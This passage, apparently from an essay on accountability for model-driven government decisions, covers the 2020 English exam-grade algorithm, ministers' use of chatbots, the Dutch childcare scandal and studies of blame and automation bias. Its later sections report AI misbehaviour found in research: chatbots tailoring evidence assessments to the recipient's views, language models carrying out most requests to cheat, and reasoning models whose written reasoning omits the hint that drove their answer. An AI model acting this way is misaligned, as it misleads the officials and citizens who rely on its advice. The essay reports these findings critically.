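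The outstanding student is ranked first, and the teacher has predicted an A*. Nationally, about 36% of students with such GCSE results would have earned an A* in an exam, so this student adds only about 0.36 of an A* to the class's expected total. That rounds down to zero, so the calculation gives the student an A. The student is just below the A* boundary, so the fourth step could still raise the grade, but only if it happened to lower that boundary.

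The student ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass, because 5% of the school's earlier students failed.

The method also gave no credit to schools whose results had been improving. Ofqual did not trust such trends because it had found that very few schools improved faster than the national average two years in a row.

### Small classes and private schools

Past results are a poor guide when a class has only a few students, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the past data, which is 2 / (1/this year + 1/past). Students got their teachers' grades if this mean was below 5. The weight on those grades fell steadily between 5 and 15, and above 15 Ofqual ignored them. A school with 8 students this year and 24 in the past data had a harmonic mean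 of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

Students in small classes did better because teachers' grades were generous. Among students with GCSE records, the share of A* grades in Latin was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics. Ofqual had expected this and considered marking everyone down to cancel out the generosity, but decided that this would be unfair to students in larger classes.

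Private schools often have small classes, and they gained the most. The table shows the share of A-level grades that were A or A*.

| Type of school | 2019 | Calculated grades, 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside local council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
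| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Taylor told the committee that the method had reduced private schools' advantage. He compared the calculated grades with the teachers' grades, while his critics compared the calculated grades with the previous year's exam results.

There was a similar dispute about poorer students. The committee's chair cited figures showing that the method cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.3 for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups in the final grades were similar to those in earlier years. This is a fair answer about groups, and earlier research suggested that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students more often than others. But the method can give a group's strongest students grades that are too low even when the group's average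 is right, as it did in the invented school.

The calculation lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted, or about 280,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

### How accurate was it?

Ofqual had tested about eleven versions of the method on data from 2019, for which it knew the real results. The version it chose predicted the exact grade for 68% of students in history, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. In 51 of 55 subjects, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students, excluding classes of fewer than ten.

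Ofqual's interim report compares these figures with ordinary exam marking, where an examiner and a senior examiner may also give the same work different grades. It finds the two about equally reliable. But the comparison overstates the calculation's reliability, because the test assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly. And a student who needed an A for a university place could still lose it if the calculated grade was one too low.

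The other versions were not much better. In the four A-level subjects for which Ofqual published a full comparison, the best version beat the chosen one by at most about two percentage points. This supports Taylor's claim that a better algorithm "would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable" (Research Live, *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*).

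### The warnings

Ofqual had a panel of statistical and assessment experts, and its first consultation drew more than 12,500 responses. When Ofqual asked whether past results should carry more weight than teachers' grades, 54% agreed. The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, offered help, but the two could not agree on terms because Ofqual wanted a confidentiality agreement. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual told schools that it would not publish the precise details of the model until results day, which was too late for outsiders to prevent any faults they found.

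Some people found the main fault anyway. *Exam Results 2020*, a memo by a senior Cabinet Office official (MacNamara, 2020), describes several warnings. In June, Jon Coles, the head of a large group of schools and a former senior official in the education department, objected that the model ignored teachers' grades. Williamson met Coles on 15 July and then told Ofqual he was concerned that the model was lowering so many grades. Ofqual said it could not make the model more flexible, and the discussion turned to appeals.

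On 31 July Tim Oates, of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, warned the department that his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 strong students whom the model would treat unfairly. He suggested giving their names to universities. The department and Ofqual decided to leave the problem to appeals, which MacNamara calls the wrong decision. Taylor told the committee that only a person could judge such cases properly, and that Ofqual had planned to contact the students on results day. The students would still have had to argue for grades that officials already suspected they deserved.

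### Four days in August

Scotland had dropped a similar method after a public outcry, shortly before the English results came out. Williamson responded by announcing that English students could appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice exams that schools set. Ofqual had advised him that this was extremely risky, because it did not see how to run such appeals within its legal duties.

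By Taylor's account, Ofqual agreed rules for these appeals with the department and Williamson's office, and published them at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. That evening Williamson called to say the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten and took the rules down. The board expected mock appeals to give 85% or 90% of students their teachers' grades anyway, and to leave out students who had no suitable mock result. On Sunday evening it decided to use the teachers' grades for everyone.

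The government announced the change on Monday. Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher, so at least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or A*, about one and a half times the share in 2019.

### The "mutant algorithm"

On 26 August Johnson told students at a Leicestershire school that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames 'mutant algorithm' for exams debacle* (2020). The algorithm had done roughly what Williamson asked, although the word "mutant" suggests that it had turned into something nobody intended. Of the grades it produced, 27.6% were A or A*, close to the previous year's 25.2%. Ofqual attributed the rise partly to small classes and partly to giving students the benefit of the doubt.

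Two days before the speech, MacNamara had written her memo, apparently to Johnson. If he read it, he knew that the algorithm was only part of the explanation. Her list of what went wrong starts with the department's decision to make resisting grade inflation its top priority, which "set the ground for a difficult summer". She criticised the algorithm, citing a report that one student had got a D in mathematics and an A in further mathematics. But she also found that the department had not tested the algorithm's technical side and may not have understood it, that Ofqual had shared the full model late, and that the centre of government had failed to hold either body to account.

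Officials lost their jobs, but ministers, including Williamson, who had issued the direction, kept theirs. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned, and Williamson denied forcing her out, The London Economic reported. Jonathan Slater, the department's most senior official, had to leave because Johnson had concluded that there was "a need for fresh official leadership", according to The Canary.

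Ofqual was not entirely clear about who was responsible either. Taylor apologised and accepted a share of the blame. He agreed that Ofqual alone had made the decisions about developing the algorithm, but also described "continuous collaboration" with the department, which sat with Ofqual and the exam boards on a joint programme board. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, summed up Ofqual's position as "Not me, guv". After the West Coast rail failure, the Macpherson review had recommended a single named owner for every important government model. In this case the minister could blame the regulator, which could in turn blame the minister's policy.

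### Where the real choice lay

Any method would have given some students the wrong grade, so someone had to decide which mistakes mattered more. Ofqual discussed this choice openly in its interim report. It said that a grade that is too low harms a student far more than one that is too high, which was a reason to be generous. It weighed this against Williamson's direction, the credibility of the grades, and fairness to students who would compete with the class of 2020 for places and jobs, and chose to hold the national totals roughly steady.

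There was a good case for that choice. Under the teachers' grades, students lost out if their school had been strict, and Ofqual had no way to correct for this. But holding the totals down meant that some students had to lose a grade through no fault of their own. Taylor gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it in the exam. Under the calculation, about 200 also had to miss out, but they were picked by their school's past results and their place in a ranking. Taylor told the committee that the basic mistake had been to think people would ever accept such a system.

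Williamson made the main choice in March, before the algorithm existed, but Ofqual was not simply obeying orders. Taylor explained that Ofqual could refuse a direction that contradicted its legal duties, which included keeping public confidence. Ofqual also had a duty to maintain standards, so it might have chosen much the same course without Williamson.

The Office for Statistics Regulation at first said that it did not regulate how public bodies use models. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) wrote on 14 August to ask for a review anyway, and the watchdog published one in March 2021. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* covers all four countries of the UK, which had used broadly similar methods. The watchdog worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash. Its director general, Ed Humpherson, complained in *Securing public confidence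 in algorithms* (2021) that public debate swung between "blind optimism" about algorithms and "complete rejection" of them. The review did not evaluate the policy decisions behind the grades, including Williamson's decision to prioritise limiting grade inflation.

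## What officials do with AI advice, and who gets the blame

Ofqual published its method for calculating the 2020 grades, so a student with a wrong grade could find out how Ofqual had arrived at it, but someone who takes advice from a chatbot may leave no record. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses AI chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three additions, thinks about the answer and asks again, usually four or five times.

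*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountable automated systems, describes the group's freedom of information request for Wildberger's chatbot prompts. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. It is hard to see how a digital minister's thinking about digital policy could fall outside that function.

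### What is known about official use

Britain has released a little more. New Scientist magazine obtained seven fairly simple questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He had asked which podcasts to appear on, but also why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which is a policy question. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

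Many officials use such tools too. In the summer of 2025 the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, about five each. By October the government was closing it, partly because officials could use commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot. The Ministry of Justice arranged access to ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants.

These figures show that officials use chatbots, but not whether the answers change their decisions. The best-known suspected example of a chatbot influencing a decision is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Outsiders worked out the formula behind the tariffs and noticed that several chatbots, when asked how to fix trade deficits, suggested the same formula with warnings that it was much too simple. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the connection. An official could have thought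 of such a simple formula unaided, and there is no way to tell without seeing any prompts that officials used.

AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots answer the kind of question an official might ask. In one test, the prompt came from a policy analyst who needed to answer two emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from that of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. Both emails said the sender wanted to be evidence-based and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office said it favoured caution about regulation, both with "medium" confidence.

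AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also stated different opinions. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong rules and feared the power of big companies, while Merz's office worried about the cost of compliance. The prompt also asked for replies that were as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a stated opinion. The distinction hardly matters to a minister, because a real briefing request usually contains both.

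A second test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power and asked for a rating of the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to an economics institute at a Zurich university, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The lower score came with the explanation that the foundation was unlikely to have said this. The testers had indeed invented the attribution, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is good. Many people would take an argument more seriously if it had convinced an opponent.

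The tests were small, and they show that such reversals happen, but not how often. Similar changes often made no difference, and some of the chatbot's answers included a note that the prompt asked it to support a particular assumption.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

Most of these officials use a chatbot to think or write. The United Arab Emirates wants AI to do government work as well. On 23 April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* says the agents will analyse information, make decisions and carry out authorised tasks.

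The official target requires agents in 50% of "sectors, services and operations" by 2028. This is looser than the headlines suggest, because a department could use an agent in a service without letting it decide anything important. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that the cabinet has since approved a first list of federal services, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public.

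The incentives may matter more than the exact target. According to News On AIR (2026), an Indian public broadcaster's news service, federal bodies will be assessed on how quickly they adopt AI tools and redesign their work. Adoption is easy to count, but a wrongly refused application may stay hidden unless the applicant complains. American advisers in Vietnam made a similar mistake when they judged coastal patrols by the number of boats searched. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed leads the whole programme, but he can't be the decision owner for every permit that an AI agent refuses.

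### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had already acted on scores they couldn't explain. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model's risk scores to decide which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model learned from past cases which characteristics went with errors or fraud, instead of following rules that an official had written. One characteristic it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

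The applications with the highest risk scores went to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why an application had scored so highly, so a parent who asked what they had done to arouse suspicion could not get a proper answer. The Dutch reviewers had only the score, whereas someone with the tables could recalculate Vietnam's hamlet ratings, even though those were secret.

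The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded that a family repay its entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next one. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in the risk model.

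The model explains only part of the scandal. Officials used it to choose people for checks, but the harsh repayments came from the law and from how officials and judges applied it. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, not through the model. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, so in this case using an algorithm did not keep people from being blamed.

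### Do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias means following a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in places such as cockpits, where people missed problems that an automatic system had failed to flag and followed its wrong instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias with AI, for example in medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface design, and whether people have to answer for the result.

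Experiments on government decisions have been less alarming. Researchers in the Netherlands showed 605 people a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

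The second experiment also tested selective adherence, or following a machine's advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The participants were already biased, and the advice gave them a respectable reason to act on that bias.

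In a third experiment, the researchers tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. Nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

Interviews with front-line public officials also suggest that few obey algorithms blindly. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that most officials combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the output was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. But these are the officials' own accounts, and few people would admit to an interviewer that they do whatever the computer suggests.

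*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, describes the economist Alex Albright's study of actual bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges may also have simply found the recommendation informative, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

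The Dutch experiments and the Kentucky study may both be right. The Dutch participants had evidence in front of them that contradicted the advice, while a judge with a borderline case has no clear evidence either way, which is when advice can matter most. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise an unfamiliar subject is in a weaker position than either, because the summary may leave out the evidence that would contradict it.

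Chatbots can also change people's views on questions that have no factual answer. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Most of those who read advice in favour said the sacrifice was right, compared with a minority of those who read advice against it. The dilemma was hypothetical, so the effect may be smaller on an experienced official making a real decision.

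### Does the public blame the official less?

If Albright is right, judges expect an algorithm to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues tested whether it does. In two surveys, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others the judge had followed or overruled an algorithm, a probation officer, or both.

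People put slightly more blame on a judge who had the algorithm's advice than on one who decided alone. The difference was 9% of the scale when the judge followed the advice and 6% when the judge overruled it. People also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. In a further survey of 1,423 people, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

One possible reason, from that last survey, is that some respondents thought a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the duty to decide. They wrote comments such as "they hold the office". This explanation is tentative, as Ozer and colleagues acknowledge, because the statistical result behind it was not very robust. When the judge had overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least.

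This might not hold outside a courtroom or outside the United States. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by public bodies. Respondents held a public body just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had, but more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one from outside.

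This last finding matters for chatbots because few governments can build the language models behind them. Britain closed Redbox while its officials were moving to products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. If the Dutch result applies to advice as well, buying a chatbot from one of these companies protects a government from some of the blame it would face if it had built its own.

A Chinese experiment contradicts the main Dutch and American result. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) studied 1,098 citizens and found that they blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. The difference might reflect how people in each country see their government or AI. But the studies also described different mistakes, and an administrative error may seem more like a technical fault than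 discrimination or a fatal release does. Nobody has run the same scenario in all three countries.

Results also vary when people judge the AI itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about harm involving an AI system and its user. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites two studies of cars with conflicting results. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made a mistake, and in the other they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

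Another study cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine, but expected developers to pay more. The paper also discusses the "moral crumple zone", where too much blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. An official with ten minutes to approve a chatbot's draft could be blamed in this way, while the minister who ordered the chatbot's use is not.

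People may blame chatbots more than older programs because chatbots sound like people. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they* describes research from Sookmyung Women's University in South Korea, which found that people who see an AI as human-like blame it more and the people involved less. The researcher worries that this makes AI a convenient scapegoat.

### An experiment with real punishment

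People can blame someone without spending anything, so Leib and colleagues gave them a chance to pay for punishment. Decision-makers could keep 100 points and give a charity nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or to share, from either a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023.

A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They knew what the advice had recommended and who or what had written it, but did not read the advice itself. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, worth £4 per hundred, to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The table shows how much they spent on average to punish someone who had kept everything.

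| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| A person advised selfishness | 4.35 |
| AI advised selfishness | 4.33 |
| A person advised sharing | 6.21 |
| AI advised sharing | 6.03 |

Advice to be selfish reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or from AI. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a one-point difference between the two. Yet the judges thought people who had followed AI advice were more responsible for their choice than people who had followed human advice.

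People who ignored a human adviser's selfish advice and shared with the charity still received slightly more punishment than people who shared without any advice, 2.24 points compared with 1.92. An official might therefore have some reason to fear overruling an adviser, although Ozer and colleagues did not find that overruling an algorithm was any worse for the judge than following it.

Each decision-maker in this experiment received one piece of advice and could not ask for another, whereas an official with a chatbot can ask repeatedly. If people go easier on someone whose adviser agreed, and never learn how many times that person asked, an official can keep asking until the chatbot agrees and so have an excuse before making the decision.

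A chatbot's human manner may make it more useful for sharing blame. Experienced managers who want to share responsibility for a decision prefer human advisers to algorithms, because a human can take some of the blame. But this preference weakens if managers see the algorithm as socially competent, and chatbots seem much more socially competent than the forecasting programs managers are used to.

### Giving a machine a goal

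In the experiments on advice, a person still makes the decision. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when people hand the task itself to an AI. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and reported them for one cent per dot. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

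Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, by writing the rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing training examples | about 50% |
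| Through a program, by setting a goal | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results among those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the instructions people had to give. To cheat by writing a rule, someone has to write "if the die shows 1, report 6", which is plainly a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention lying. A minister who tells an AI system to cut benefit fraud, without saying how, would be in a similar position to the person turning the dial.

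In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But across this study and a similar one about tax, the language models carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money.

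These tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of each request reduced cheating the most, while general reminders to be honest often had little effect. The experiments also involved tiny sums of money, and nobody in them risked their career or reputation.

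The finding about human agents may be the most important for governments. Officials who carry out a decision can object to it, and in several of the earlier cases some did. The department's lawyers questioned how officials had set the loans for the West Coast franchise, and analysts in Vietnam told their superiors that the official count understated the enemy's strength. Their objections often failed but left evidence for later investigators. An AI agent that does the work without objecting would leave no such evidence.

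### What is new about an AI adviser

People could misuse models long before there were chatbots. The IIASA energy team changed its inputs until it liked the results, and banks tested mortgage pools on S&P's own program until they found one that earned a high rating. Both groups had to change a number, and someone could later find the change. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so an official could keep asking until they got an answer they liked, without changing any input.

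Suppose a chatbot supports a minister's plan in one out of five conversations (an invented figure). If the minister starts five separate conversations, the chance of at least one favourable answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. After ten conversations it is 89%. The minister can then truthfully quote the favourable answer. Rewording the question can produce one faster, as the nuclear power test showed.

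Asking an AI several times is not wrong in itself. German federal guidelines recommend trying several prompts, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. Keeping all the answers can show how uncertain the advice is, but an official can also quote the most convenient one and discard the rest.

An official will often get a welcome answer on the first try because of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to fit its answer to what the user seems to want. The emails from Esken's and Merz's offices are a small example, since each received an assessment of the evidence that matched that office's view. Officials may invite this without meaning to, because guidance on writing prompts often advises them to say which minister a briefing is for. Selective adherence makes the problem worse, because people who follow advice mainly when it confirms their beliefs now get answers that lean towards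 those beliefs.

When a traditional model produced a number, someone had to argue for it, but a chatbot also supplies the argument. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make a chatbot's advice seem more credible than the output of older automated systems. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Getting a stranger to donate differs from changing the mind of a specialist in a ministry, but ministers are often not specialists, and they rely on advisers for the subjects they know least about.

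The widespread use of a few chatbots also weakens a safeguard that worked in Washington's datawars, where opponents had their own models. If officials in two departments ask the same chatbot similar questions and get similar answers, their agreement may look like independent support. AlgorithmWatch warns of this effect but has no measurements of it inside a government.

The reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other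 cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for the answer.

The tests used exam-style questions and models from early 2025, so the percentages do not apply to a current chatbot's policy advice. But the results reveal a different problem from the one in the Dutch tax office. Officials there could not explain a risk score when they had to justify it, which might at least have warned someone that the score was not a sufficient reason to act. An official with a chatbot's answer can give a full and sensible justification, believe it, and still be wrong about where the advice came from.

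## Which safeguards kept people responsible, and which would work for AI

A safeguard can correct a model or keep someone answerable for a decision made with it. In the nine cases from Vietnam to the exam grades, safeguards often did only one of these. Accountants found the error in the West Coast rail model, but the inquiry blamed no individual official. At JPMorgan, nobody fixed the risk model in time, but investigators could later work out who had approved what.

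| Case | Decision owner | Independent review | Rival model | Published inputs and code | Stated uncertainty | Later inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam ratings and counts | None | Ignored | Overruled | Secret | None | None on the ratings |
| *The Limits to Growth* | No decision to own | After publication | Several | Two years late | Partial | None |
| One-child policy | None | None | Rejected | Partial | Partial | None |
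| IIASA energy study | None | Missed the fault at first | Ignored | A year late | Tests missed the fault | None |
| Mortgage ratings | None | Buyers stopped checking | Hardly used | Sellers exploited them | None | Yes |
| JPMorgan's trading loss | Clear only afterwards | Overridden | Dismissed | Secret | Backtesting too slow | Yes |
| West Coast franchise | Post vacant | Missed the fault | None | Secret | Warning with no known effect | Yes |
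| Pandemic projections | Ministers, who pointed to the science | By fellow modellers | For health only | Late | Occasional | Yes |
| 2020 exam grades | Disputed | Warnings set aside | None | On results day | On results day | Partial |

The safeguards worked worst where someone powerful wanted a particular answer, as in Vietnam, China and the market for mortgage securities. Criticism seems to have been enough to stop World3, which no government needed. The pandemic projections differed because they contradicted the ministers' existing plan.

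Haste explains only some of these cases. British ministers had days to decide on a lockdown, and the rail officials were working to a deadline. But China kept its one-child policy for 35 years, long enough to check a projection used to support it.

It also mattered whether outsiders could rerun the model. Critics examined and faulted World3 in detail within about a year, but nobody examined the hamlet ratings for more than forty years.

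An official who consults a chatbot may fall short on all three counts, because they choose the question, can get an answer they like within seconds, and may leave nothing that anyone else can rerun.

### A named owner who gives reasons

None of the nine cases had a person whom everyone recognised beforehand as responsible for the decision. JPMorgan came closest, but the chief executive who later accepted responsibility had also approved a higher risk limit. Putting someone in charge mainly keeps a person answerable for the decision, and at JPMorgan it did not correct the model.

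*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition for keeping people responsible, called tracing. A system's actions must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who can do neither does not meet this condition, even if formally in charge of the system.

A minister can understand the question, the evidence and the argument for a decision, and can refuse to follow the advice, even though no minister can understand how a large language model works internally. It therefore makes more sense to make a named person responsible for the decision than for the chatbot.

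*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compared 37 British and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI. Britain's public records of government AI tools have to name only an accountable role, not an individual. For some off-the-shelf models, officials may even leave the model's specification blank.

The owner should also have to give reasons in their own name. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) cite the argument that giving reasons for a decision is itself a moral act. They see a danger in leaving it to a machine that people wrongly treat as responsible.

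An official's signature under a chatbot's draft would not be enough to keep the official responsible for the decision. A ban on such drafts would be hard to enforce, but a superior or a parliamentary committee can ask the official to defend the decision in person, without notes. This would do less to correct bad advice than to keep officials responsible, because people can sincerely defend a wrong conclusion.

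### A record that others can check

Publishing a model did not reliably lead to corrections. Publication helped critics of World3, but it also helped banks exploit S&P's rating program, and it came too late for the exam grades. Records did more to keep people answerable, even when they were private at first, as at JPMorgan and in wartime Washington.

For AI advice, the record has to include the exact question, any documents the official supplied, any hidden instructions the department gave the system, the full answer, the date and the model version. It also has to include the attempts the official discarded. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the quoted answer was typical.

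Yorke's own experiment shows why the version matters. GPT-4o assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of Parliament had asked the prime minister. Yorke ran the same setup five times, using the setting that is supposed to remove most of the randomness, but 5.4% of the questions still changed topic at least once.

Those runs took place about five months after the main experiment, and both used the supplier's general name for the model instead of a dated version. Yorke therefore could not tell how much of the difference between the two came from the setup and how much from changes to the model. The raw answers from the first experiment were also lost when someone deleted the cloud storage that held them. If a researcher studying reliability can lose this evidence, a busy official will too, unless the software saves it automatically.

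Yorke proposes a short assurance record for AI evidence that matters to a decision. It would list the evidence's purpose, the version and setup that produced it, what the testers left out, which results changed between runs, and who is responsible for acting on problems. Yorke has not tested whether such records improve decisions.

A record of an AI's answer would show what the official saw, even if nobody could reproduce the answer because the supplier had withdrawn the model. The harder problem is that officials may switch to private accounts if they expect the records to be published. Governments could reduce this temptation by giving auditors immediate access and publishing the records later. They would also need to treat the use of private accounts for official business as misconduct.

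### Several models, and someone who disagrees

Rival models led to surprisingly few corrections in the nine cases. Figures from the CIA, two researchers at IIASA and JPMorgan's second risk measure all conflicted with the models in use, but the people in charge kept using the model they preferred. The rival figures were more useful afterwards, as evidence that those people could have known better.

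Asking several AI models is much cheaper than building a second model of the economy, but their agreement can mislead. Yorke compared eight reasonable ways of setting up GPT-4o to sort questions by topic, for example with or without worked examples. All eight matched the human coders' topics at similar rates (68.2% to 70.3%), but 24.3% of the questions were given different topics depending on the setup.

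All eight setups agreed on the other 908 questions, but in 191 of these, about a fifth, the human coders had chosen a different topic. The coders were not necessarily right, but the setups were all versions of one model, so their agreement does not amount to eight independent judgments. Some questions also fit more than one topic. In one that split the setups, a member of Parliament asked about women facing violence from their partners and a refuge that was running out of money. The coders and five of the setups filed this under crime, while three filed it under social welfare, which is also reasonable.

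Models from different companies should be more independent of each other, although they learn from much of the same text. Having a different person question the AI would probably help more. When Washington's datawars worked, it was because the rival model belonged to an opponent who wanted to find mistakes. A department could imitate this by giving a second official the same documents and asking them to build the best case against the proposal, using any AI tools they like.

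The official should then report the disagreements too. When Yorke dropped every question on which the setups differed, the standard setup's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. A briefing limited to points on which all the models agreed would look more reliable in the same way.

### Uncertainty, and a view written down first

Warnings about uncertainty rarely led anyone to correct a model in these cases, and they sometimes helped modelers deflect criticism. The World3 and IIASA teams could both answer critics by saying they had never made predictions.

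An official can do a basic sensitivity analysis of a chatbot's advice in minutes by changing details that should not matter. They can remove the minister's name, state the opposite preference or attribute an argument to a different organisation. If the recommendation changes, it probably depended more on the wording than on the evidence. Backtesting is harder because most policies take years to show results, but an official can ask for a forecast specific enough to check, such as the number of applications in the first six months, and keep it to compare with the result.

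None of this shows whether the advice changed the official's mind. To show that, the official has to write down a view before asking for advice. In a short note, they can record what they would do now, how confident they are, and what evidence would change their decision. Even "I don't know" is useful, because it shows that the official depended heavily on the advice.

Such a note would help outsiders distinguish the uses of a model that are hardest to tell apart. If the official had already chosen the policy and kept asking until the chatbot agreed, the advice was a justification. Others can ask which argument changed the official's mind if the note shows a change of course. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", features of a program that make users think harder about a recommendation so that they rely on it less. One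 such feature would be to withhold an answer until the user has entered a view.

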